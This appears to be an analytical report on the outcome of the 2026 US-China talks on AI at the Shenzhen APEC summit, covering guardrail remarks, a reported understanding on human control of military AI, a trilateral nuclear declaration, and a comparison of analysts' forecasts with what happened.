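On 19 November, the APEC leaders adopted the *APEC Statement on Harnessing Digital and Emerging Technologies for Employment and Prosperity* (Xinhua, 2026). They also issued the Shenzhen Outlook, a general declaration on building an Asia-Pacific community, which the People's Daily website published in Chinese (人民网, *2026年亚太经合组织领导人深圳展望*, 2026). APEC's commitments are voluntary, so neither text could oblige the United States or China to do anything about AI. A statement by 21 economies about jobs and prosperity also would not settle what the two governments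 owe each other if a dangerous model escapes.

### Trump's remarks on guardrails

Trump said after the meeting that he and Xi had agreed guardrails for AI were good, according to a Reuters report in The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Other accounts make the agreement sound firmer. Bloomberg's Catherine Thorbecke wrote in *The AI arms race has a new front* in December that Trump had said some "joint guardrails" were needed but had given no details. BigGo Finance reported that the leaders had agreed to establish "minimum guardrails".

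These versions imply different levels of commitment. Two leaders can think guardrails are good without planning to build any. If they think joint guardrails are needed, they at least share an aim. If they have agreed to establish minimum guardrails, they have made a decision that officials should now be carrying out. This last version is the strongest, but it comes from a financial news aggregator, the weakest of the sources, and China's readout does not use the word "guardrails" in any form. Reuters' version is the safest to rely on.

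Even a decision would have left open the main question of what the guardrails would require of companies, because Trump did not say. His remark is consistent with either a rule that models must refuse dangerous questions or a ban on publishing the most capable models, and Xi could have agreed with the remark while opposing both measures.

BigGo Finance also reported that Trump and Xi shared a strong interest in "superintelligence" but did not define the term, so it could refer to any kind of AI.

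Trump had been just as vague in May, when he spoke of "standard guardrails" on the flight home from Beijing. But his attitude had changed a little since September. At the Washington summit that month, he had said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), an article on ChinaTechNews. Two months later he presented guardrails as something he and Xi both favoured. That may help officials who want to negotiate, since they can now quote the president in support.

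### Bessent's statement on military AI

The most specific result became public on Friday 20 November, when Bessent, back from Shenzhen, told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. He counted this among the major achievements of Trump's trip to Asia, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), also a Reuters report.

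Bessent described the rule in more than one way. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes" (SI is the administration's abbreviation for super intelligence). But he also said AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", and later that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. A rule about any military decision would cover much more than a rule about major operations.

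| Invented case | If the rule covers any military decision | If it covers only major operations |
|---|---|---|
| An AI system reroutes an army's fuel trucks | A person must take part | Not covered |
| A patrol drone chooses and sinks one small boat | A person must take part | Probably not covered |
| A ship's computer shoots down an incoming missile | A person must take part, perhaps too slowly to save the ship | Probably not covered |
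| Military hackers let an AI agent shut down a power grid | A person must take part | Covered only if both governments call this a major military operation |
| An AI system orders a nuclear strike | A person must take part | A person must take part |

The leaders probably meant the narrower rule, if they discussed the difference at all. Navies have used automatic defences against missiles for decades because a crew cannot always react in time, and neither government was likely to give them up after one conversation.

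The word "involved" is just as vague. Suppose 60 drones attack an airbase over five minutes. An officer who has to approve every shot has five seconds for each drone. If 600 drones attack in the same time, the officer has half a second for each and is really just pressing a button while the computer decides. Or the officer could switch on the whole defence system in the morning and leave. A person is involved in all three cases, but only in the first does that person have even a little time to think.

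Trump and Xi could each have agreed to the rule in Bessent's sentence without changing their government's stated policy, much as Biden and Xi did with their 2024 statement on nuclear launches. In 2012 the Pentagon adopted a directive requiring autonomous weapons to leave commanders "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In 2021 China said at a United Nations arms conference that weapons using AI should stay under human control.

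But autonomy in smaller weapons, unlike letting a computer launch nuclear missiles, has real military advantages, so each government would be tempted to break its word. A drone that waits for an officer's approval needs a radio link, which an enemy can jam, while one that chooses its own targets can keep working without the link. The same drone may be able to do either, depending on its software, and nobody can tell which from a satellite photograph. A promise about drones would therefore need verification far more than the 2024 statement did, but Bessent did not describe any.

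#### Why only the American side reported it

China's readout does not mention military AI. Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. The claim therefore depends on Bessent's account, and he serves in Trump's government but does not run its armed forces.

Bessent may have been describing a real exchange that China preferred not to publish. Chinese officials are often reluctant to discuss their armed forces, and may have wanted their generals to study the promise first. Or Xi may have said only that AI must remain under human control, as in the readout, and Bessent applied this general principle to weapons. Trump could easily have agreed with such a remark, and he and Xi might have left with different ideas of what they had settled.

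Earlier events in 2026 give some support to this less flattering explanation. China did not confirm the "protocol" that Bessent announced in May, or the agreement on the name "super intelligence" that the White House reported in September. Shenzhen was the third summit in a row at which an American account of an understanding on AI went further than the Chinese one. Bessent's statement may still be true, but there is reason to wait for China to confirm it before treating it as an agreement between the two governments.

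Putting the understanding in writing would not be hard if both sides wanted it. In September, the two armed forces promised to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. A paragraph on AI would fit in that memorandum, and the officers negotiating it are closer than Bessent to the people who would have to obey the understanding.

Bessent said that competition over AI would not affect the understanding. In the same interview, he argued that American laboratories had to keep their technological lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. The two positions are compatible, because an army can keep a person in charge of its weapons without slowing the companies that build chatbots. So the understanding would not have slowed the race between American and Chinese companies, even if both governments had signed it.

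### Trump's APEC speech and Xi's call for cooperation

Trump told the APEC leaders on 19 November that the United States opposed global rules that he said could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that he argued regulation could hamper innovation.

Both articles contrast this with Xi's call for cooperation on safety. Xi seems to have made that call in his meeting with Trump, because it matches his sentence in the Chinese readout, though readers of the headlines might think the two leaders were answering each other from the same stage. The closest he came to it in public was on 18 November, when he told business leaders that Asia-Pacific economies should coordinate more closely on AI.

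Trump committed the United States to nothing new in his speech, but he made clear that other countries should not expect him to support a treaty open to every country or an international body with power over American companies. He was also unlikely to accept binding rules from the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China has been promoting since 2025.

An arrangement between the United States and China alone, such as an agreement to telephone each other when an AI agent escapes, is not global regulation. Trump could therefore reject global rules in his speech and praise guardrails after meeting Xi without contradicting himself, as long as the guardrails applied only to the two countries or remained undefined.

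Xi's words did not commit China to a law, a test, an inspection or a date either. The phrase "human control" is as open to different readings as a promise to make AI "safe", and a joint declaration that used it without defining it would be just as vague.

### The declaration with Putin

Trump, Xi and Putin also met for about 90 minutes at a villa in Shenzhen on 19 November. Newspim had reported eight days earlier that control of AI in nuclear weapons would be a main topic. The leaders may have discussed it, but their declaration did not mention it.

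Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) reproduces the text, which has four points:

- The three countries will work to reform the United Nations.
- They plan to produce and supply more refined fuel.
- International courts must not abuse their jurisdiction, and state officials' immunity deserves respect.
- A nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and the three countries will hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

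None of these points concerns AI, and a statement that nobody should fight a nuclear war does not address who or what may start one. In 2024, Biden and Xi took the position that people must decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon. The United States and China did not repeat that position, and Russia did not join it. The United States and China may still hold it, since leaders often leave old policies out of new texts.

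Croucher (2026) points out in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* that the sentence about nuclear war dates from 1985, when Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev issued it. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council repeated it in January 2022. Croucher also notes that the new dialogue has no date, venue or agenda. In 1987, by contrast, Reagan and Gorbachev welcomed an agreement to open nuclear risk reduction centres in both capitals, which gave officials a permanent line for exchanging notices. On the scale used here, the 1987 agreement created a working channel, while the Shenzhen declaration contains only a promise to talk.

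Putin said that the declaration set no ambitious goals and that nobody would force countries to comply with it, according to The Korea Times.

AI could still come up if the nuclear dialogue begins. China has always refused three-way negotiations with the United States and Russia on reducing nuclear arsenals, arguing that its own is much smaller than theirs. It might be more willing to discuss preventing false alarms, because a rule about warning systems would not require any country to give up warheads. AI in warning systems would be an obvious subject for such talks, but the secrecy around those systems would make it difficult to discuss.

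Both versions of Bessent's understanding on military AI would cover nuclear launches, since a nuclear strike is a major military operation. If China confirmed the understanding, which would not include Russia, the two governments would have restated their 2024 position and extended it to conventional war.

### The AI dialogue and the incident channel by early December

In September the two governments had promised to hold the next exchange of their AI dialogue in November. Bessent raised expectations again on 10 November, when he told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue. Among other things, he hoped for exchanges on pre-release testing and human judgement.

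Reports of that speech differed on whether the dialogue had started. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, reported Bessent as saying that the two countries had already launched it. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) summarised the plan as "a new Shenzhen dialogue", which suggested that officials would hold it at the summit. A week later, on 17 November, EconoTimes still described the talks as due.

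It is unclear whether the November round took place. By early December, neither government appears to have published a date, a list of delegates or an account of the discussions. Both governments publicly described the May 2024 Geneva talks soon after they took place, so there would probably be some public record of a full meeting of experts in November 2026.

The governments might also say that they had kept their promise in Shenzhen, since they had promised an exchange of views, the leaders exchanged views on AI, and Bessent was there. They had probably counted the AI part of their trade consultations in the same generous way in September. But Berkowitz had reported then that the dialogue itself would "meet by November", and most readers would have expected officials to meet and discuss AI for more than a few minutes. A conversation between presidents cannot replace that, because even if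 Trump and Xi agreed that models need testing, somebody else would have to compare the tests.

The governments also did not say who would lead the talks, which mattered because mismatched teams had caused trouble in Geneva. Bessent spoke for the American side before and after the summit. On the Chinese side, He Lifeng had handled the September trade consultations in which AI came up, but China had not publicly named him or anyone else to lead its delegation to the AI dialogue.

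The questions about the incident channel's staff and procedure that were open on 17 November appear to have had no public answer since. Neither the Chinese readout nor Reuters' report of Bessent's interview after the summit mentions the channel. By early December, there was no public evidence that either government could use it.

It seems unlikely that the two sides quietly opened a hotline, perhaps between Bessent's office and He's, because Bessent was looking for achievements to announce on 20 November. A hotline that officials had tested would have been easier to defend on television than an unwritten understanding about weapons. Bessent also had reason to mention one when he complained of cyberattacks using Chinese models, since warning each other of such attacks would be among its most useful purposes. Instead he named the American technological lead as the best defence.

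Of the areas where Bessent expressed hopes on 10 November, the Shenzhen summit produced a reported result only on human judgement, and only for military decisions. The two countries announced nothing there about how they would test models before release or warn each other of accidents.

### Where the results fall on the scale

| Subject | State in early December 2026 | Kind of result |
|---|---|---|
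| Guardrails for AI | Trump's remarks, without details | Spoken understanding |
| Humans in military decisions | Bessent's account, with no Chinese text to match | Spoken understanding |
| AI under human control | Xi's view, in China's readout | One government's written position, short of a joint text |
| AI dialogue | Promised in September; no published account of a November round | Promise to talk |
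| Incident channel | Promised in September; no named staff or published procedure | Promise to build a working channel |
| AI in nuclear weapons | Absent from the three-way declaration | No new result |

None of these is a substantive agreement, because neither government put a specific commitment in writing. Verification therefore did not arise.

The summit produced little more on trade. Bessent reported a "robust discussion" but gave no specifics. Reuters expected the leaders to settle the planned tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods from each country, and the future of the tariff truce, at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. BigGo Finance's earlier report that they had agreed to maintain the truce now looks doubtful.

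China published Xi's sentence about human control, so it is firmer than anything Trump or Bessent said, and other governments can quote it back to Beijing. But Trump's name is not attached to it, and it doesn't require anyone to act. The military understanding is more definite, but the only account of it is American. If both governments published Bessent's sentence in the same words, as they did with the dialogue in September, they would have a joint text on military AI. To make it a specific commitment, they would also have to say which operations count as major and what the person involved must do.

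## How the forecasts compare with the result

### Assessments after the summit

Analysts who looked back on the Shenzhen summit mostly found it friendly but said it achieved little. In *Takeaways from the 2026 APEC Shenzhen Summit*, the political scientist Zhiqun Zhu (2026) saw "more pomp and circumstance than substance" in the APEC gathering as a whole. None of Zhu's five main points mentions an agreement on AI. Zhu discusses AI only as a subject of rivalry between the US and China, and expects that rivalry to continue despite improved relations.

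Bloomberg columnist Catherine Thorbecke, writing specifically about AI on 1 December, was harsher. She called the understanding on military AI that Bessent described "the lowest imaginable bar for cooperation" and said "even a skeptic like me had hoped for more." She also wrote that "consequential AI safety talks" were supposed to take place alongside the leaders' meeting. The only official account of them she cited was the one line in China's readout, which is another reason to doubt that officials held a full round of the AI dialogue in Shenzhen.

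CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026), published the day after the summit, cites analysts who thought that the new American chip rule, the unfinished tariff deal and political change in Washington would test the détente. The National Committee on US–China Relations (NCUSCR), an American non-profit, interviewed Kyle Chan and the China specialist Henrietta Levin on 23 November for *Summarizing Shenzhen* (2026). In its introduction, the committee wrote that "many pressing issues" were still on the table, with the leaders due to meet again at the G20 in December.

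Bessent gave the most favorable assessment, counting the military understanding among the trip's major achievements. Among journalists, Udinmwen (2026) came closest to agreeing with him, in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The TechRadar article's summary line was that China and the United States "finally agree on something", but its headline included the caveat that neither side had explained how the rule would work. Nobody outside the two governments seems to have called the AI result better than expected.

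### The forecasts one by one

A forecast that something "may" happen is compatible with any outcome, so the table marks such forecasts as too vague to score. "Washington" means the September summit.

| Who | Date in 2026 | About | Prediction | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | 12 September | No particular summit | A one-page deal on standards and testing would not be difficult | No such deal by early December | Looks wrong so far |
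| Atlantic Council | 14 September | Washington | Don't count on a slowdown, but don't count the leaders out | No slowdown | Too vague to score |
| Jiang Tianjiao, Fudan University | 20 September | Washington | Perhaps a statement of principles; concrete joint steps unlikely | A promise of an incident channel, but no principles and no working group | Partly held |
| Kevin Allison, in Lewis and colleagues | 21 September | Washington | At best a working group, hotline or framework for talks | Promises of a dialogue and a channel | Held |
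| Campbell | 22 September | Washington | No sweeping deal; perhaps narrower cooperation | The same promises | First half held; second half too vague |
| Former Trump official, in Goddard | 23 September | Washington and later | No AI deal to be had | The same promises | Depends on the meaning of "deal" |
| Daniel Kritenbrink | 25 September | No particular summit | An AI hotline would probably not work | No public sign of a working line | Too early to tell |
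| Analysts in ABC News | 29 September | Near future | Substantial cooperation unlikely any time soon | Only spoken understandings since | Held so far |
| Sam Bresnick | 30 September | Near future | Binding mutual rules off the table | None | Held so far |
| Matt Sheehan and Kyle Chan | 6 October | November talks | A regular dialogue and a way to communicate about incidents are feasible | No published round, no working line | No support so far |
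| Unnamed sources in the South China Morning Post | 23 October | Shenzhen | AI cooperation is a possible deliverable | No joint text on AI | Not delivered, but too hedged to call wrong |
| Scott Bessent | 10 November | Shenzhen | The summit would advance the AI dialogue | One understanding, on military decisions, which China has not confirmed | Mostly wrong |
| Risk analyst quoted by CNBC | 18 November | Shenzhen | An AI security hotline is possible | None announced | Too vague to score |

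The doubters' forecasts were more accurate than the optimists', but the comparison slightly favors the doubters because forecasts without a date are hard to prove wrong. All four forecasts in the table that name Shenzhen or the November talks came from people who saw a chance of progress. The doubters spoke about Washington or the near future in general. Someone who expects no progress for years has no reason to name a date.

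A forecaster who had predicted a repeat of May's Beijing summit would have done about as well as any of the specialists, without a theory of competition or mistrust. The Next Web's *Trump leaves Beijing saying he and Xi talked AI guardrails* included "Nothing was signed" in its headline. Apart from the name of the city, the same headline would have been accurate in November. Chip sales had also changed little. In May, deliveries of Nvidia's H200 to ten approved Chinese buyers had stalled, and six months later Bessent said Chinese companies were ordering few of them.

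Jiang's other prediction, that each government might take safety measures of its own, looks more plausible now than it did in September. China's planning agency has since promised legislation covering the whole life cycle of AI, although it is unclear whether the Washington summit influenced this.

### How little one result proves

Suppose, for illustration, that the doubters had given a written AI agreement at Shenzhen a 5 percent chance and the optimists had given it 30 percent. The doubters would then have put the chance of no agreement at 95 percent, and the optimists at 70 percent. The ratio of 95 to 70 is about 1.4 to 1, so the outcome favours the doubters only slightly. A reader who thought both groups equally credible before the summit should now be about 58 percent confident in the doubters.

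A signed agreement would have been much stronger evidence than the lack of one, because both groups thought failure more likely than success. It would have favoured the optimists by 0.30 to 0.05, or 6 to 1, and raised the same reader's confidence in them to about 86 percent.

The year's earlier summits add only modest support for the doubters. If the same odds had applied at Beijing and Washington, and the three meetings were independent tests, the combined evidence would favour them by about 2.5 to 1. Passing 10 to 1 would take eight summits in a row without an agreement. But the meetings were not independent, since the same two leaders brought the same disputes to each, so 2.5 to 1 is too high.

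#### Figures from forecasting sites

The available probabilities concern different agreements. In March 2026, users of Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events, put a 9 percent chance on at least the United States and China signing an agreement by the end of the year to restrict frontier AI research in order to reduce the risk of human extinction. A few days later the figure was 6 percent.

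If two forecasters had held those views, a year without such an agreement would favour the more pessimistic one by only 0.94 to 0.91, or 1.03 to 1, which is practically no evidence.

A more modest Manifold question, *US-China Track 1 AI dialogue commits to shared AI safety benchmark*, comes closer to what Bessent wanted from the talks. It concerns whether the official AI dialogue will commit to a shared safety benchmark or evaluation framework by the end of 2027. The market showed a 25 percent probability in May, but it appears to have attracted no bets, so that figure probably reflects little more than the starting probability.

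In late 2024, users of the forecasting site Metaculus put a 35 percent chance on the two countries signing a treaty to control or monitor AI development before 2030, and 70 percent before 2040 (*Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development*). Spread evenly over the five years to 2030, 35 percent comes to about 8 percent a year, or about 1 percent for the seven weeks between 1 October and the Shenzhen summit.

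Spreading the probability evenly over time is too simple, because governments tend to sign agreements at summits. Trump and Xi had four meetings planned for 2026, counting the G20 in December. If the year's 8 percent were divided equally among them, Shenzhen would get 2 percent. A person could therefore have been quite hopeful about a treaty within five years and still have thought one at Shenzhen very unlikely. The result gives that person little reason to change their mind.

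#### The missing November round

In September both governments promised in writing to hold the next exchange of the AI dialogue in November. Whether they keep that promise is more revealing than the lack of an agreement. Suppose an optimist was 90 percent sure that officials would meet and that the meeting would be publicly reported by the end of that month, while a doubter was 50 percent sure. If no report appears by then, the result favours the doubter's forecast by 0.50 to 0.10, or 5 to 1.

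These figures are invented too, but the difference in scale is real. An optimist could have correctly expected no treaty in November. They would find it much harder to explain why two governments that meant to talk about AI would miss their own date, or meet without announcing it. Counting the leaders' conversation as the promised exchange would weaken the conclusion, but the result would still give optimists little support.

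### Competition, mistrust and regulation as explanations

Kreps expected little because of competition, The Economist because of mistrust, and Allison because of different ideas of risk. The lack of a written agreement fits all three explanations equally well, so it cannot help us choose between them. We can learn more from results that one of these obstacles should have prevented but another should have allowed.

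| Possible result | If competition was the obstacle | If mistrust was the obstacle | If different regulation was the obstacle | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A limit on the largest training runs | Very unlikely | Very unlikely without verification | Unlikely | None |
| A promise that companies will test new models | Possible, if tests cause little delay | Unlikely without verification | Unlikely | None |
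| A staffed incident line | Likely | Possible | Likely | No public sign of one |
| A vague joint sentence on human control | Likely | Likely | Likely | None |

The last two rows are hard to explain, because none of the three reasons should have ruled out either result. The same obstacles existed in September, when the two governments published nearly identical sentences on AI. If those obstacles were the whole explanation, Shenzhen should have produced at least as much.

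#### Evidence on each reason

Washington's chip restrictions, issued three days before the summit, are the best evidence that the two countries are still competing. Zhu treats them as a sign that the technology contest will continue and expects even tighter export controls after the Nvidia scandal, but notes that Trump's cabinet is divided on the question. Thorbecke describes Jensen Huang's ouster from Nvidia as "short-lived", so the scandal may have changed the argument in Washington less than it first seemed. A government trying this hard to hold back its rival is unlikely to agree to slow its own AI development.

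But competition has not stopped companies from accepting some restraint. Thorbecke reports that Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of its latest Kimi model, and that Zhipu carried out security reviews before releasing a new model in stages. Alibaba has kept the more powerful version of its latest flagship model closed, which may be a safety measure or just a way to charge for it.

Competition also doesn't explain the military understanding well. Autonomous weapons offer real advantages, so they should have been one of the harder subjects to agree on. Yet they are the only subject on which either government reported a specific result, and if Bessent's account is right, the leaders went further on them than on anything else.

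Thorbecke blames mutual distrust, and adds that some people in the United States regard Beijing itself as the AI safety risk. China's silence about what Bessent announced is consistent with that view. The declaration that Trump, Xi and Putin issued the same day counts against it. According to the text Xinhua published, the three countries "will conduct a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks", so mistrust did not prevent every joint text, even on nuclear weapons. That promise was easy to make because it had no details that a country could violate. A sentence on AI could have been just as vague and easy to sign, but the leaders did not include one.

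*APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics* (Castillo and Kurtenbach 2026, Associated Press) reports that Trump told the other APEC leaders he would oppose "globalist" efforts to regulate or stifle AI. His statement is the clearest evidence that regulation was an obstacle. The military understanding also supports this explanation because it concerns the two governments' own armed forces and would require no new rules for companies.

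However, the two governments' views of AI's dangers may be closer than Allison thought in September. That month China published version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which explicitly adds the risk of losing control of AI. Thorbecke sees this as a sign that policymakers in both countries agree about some of the biggest dangers. They could still disagree about what to require of companies, but the claim that they fear different things is now a weaker reason to expect failure.

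#### Other explanations

In May, the Institute for Peace & Diplomacy (2026) offered a different explanation for the lack of progress at Beijing. It argued that AI is "structurally harder to negotiate than tariff schedules" because it has both civilian and military uses, changes quickly and matters to each country's wider strategy. This is a persuasive explanation of why a full treaty would take years, but it explains less about Shenzhen, where the two governments did not finish their tariff deal either.

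A more mundane explanation is that the leaders were busy and officials had prepared little on AI. According to the headline of Castillo and Kurtenbach's article, big power politics eclipsed talk of open trade and AI at the gathering. Zhu also thought the meeting with Putin drew the most attention, and that even there the leaders wanted different things: Trump to discuss nuclear disarmament, Putin to end the war in Ukraine on his terms, and Xi to revive China's economy and keep politics at home stable. China had not publicly named anyone to lead its side on AI.

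Poor preparation explains the missing hotline better than the three usual reasons do. A hotline needs staff and a procedure, and someone must be responsible for arranging them. This explanation partly overlaps with the others, since governments prepare what they care about, and officials who expect a rival to ignore the line will not hurry to install it.

Neither government is known to have proposed limits on AI development at Shenzhen, so the summit provides almost no evidence about whether competition or mistrust is the bigger obstacle to such limits.

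### What should count as success

Some people would object that the doubters were bound to be right because they counted only a broad deal as a real one. By that standard, the 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow would have been a failure, because it limited no weapons. A reader who had heard only that there would be no deal would have had little reason to expect the channel that analysts in The News International valued highly in September.

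The objection is fair when applied to the former Trump official and to headlines that turned "no grand bargain" into "no deal". Anyone can defend such a forecast indefinitely by deciding afterwards that whatever the governments agreed was not really a deal.

Most of the named doubters have a good defense of their forecasts, though. Allison, Campbell and Bresnick all considered both a modest outcome and an ambitious one, and thought only the modest one was achievable.

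At Shenzhen, the two governments made no publicly visible, specific written commitment, let alone a broad deal. A broad deal would have required caps, inspectors and perhaps new laws, but a specific commitment could have been much smaller. For example, the governments could have published one sentence promising that a named office in each capital would answer the incident line at any hour, beginning on 1 January.

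The optimists' best reply is that eight weeks is a short time for two bureaucracies, since even the trade board needed four months for its first plan. They can argue that the Washington promises are still in progress and that it is too early to call the channel a failure. This is reasonable for a while, but it becomes less so with each month in which neither government names an office or reports a meeting, and the promised November round is already overdue.

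The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether a promise to build something counts as a result. Someone who thinks it does can call Washington a success and Shenzhen a pause. Neither summit achieved anything on AI if the test is what officials can use, except possibly Bessent's understanding, which would count only if China confirmed it.

Thorbecke suggests looking elsewhere for progress. An analysis she cites found that developers had published a safety report with only 3.6 percent, or about 31, of 857 model releases between 2021 and 15 September 2026. Since then, Tencent has published an 81-page report on its Hy4 model that includes independent evaluations of the most serious risks. She says it is the first major Chinese AI company to do so. DeepSeek has paid an outside group to assess whether its V4 Pro system could escape human control.

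She thinks that appealing to each side's self-interest is more likely to yield progress than an agreement between leaders. Researchers in both countries can read companies' safety reports without a treaty, and a company that fears a disaster with its own product has a reason to test it whatever Trump and Xi agree. But publication is voluntary and a company can stop at any time, and a safety report does not help an official in Guangzhou who needs to find out within the hour whether an attack is an accident.
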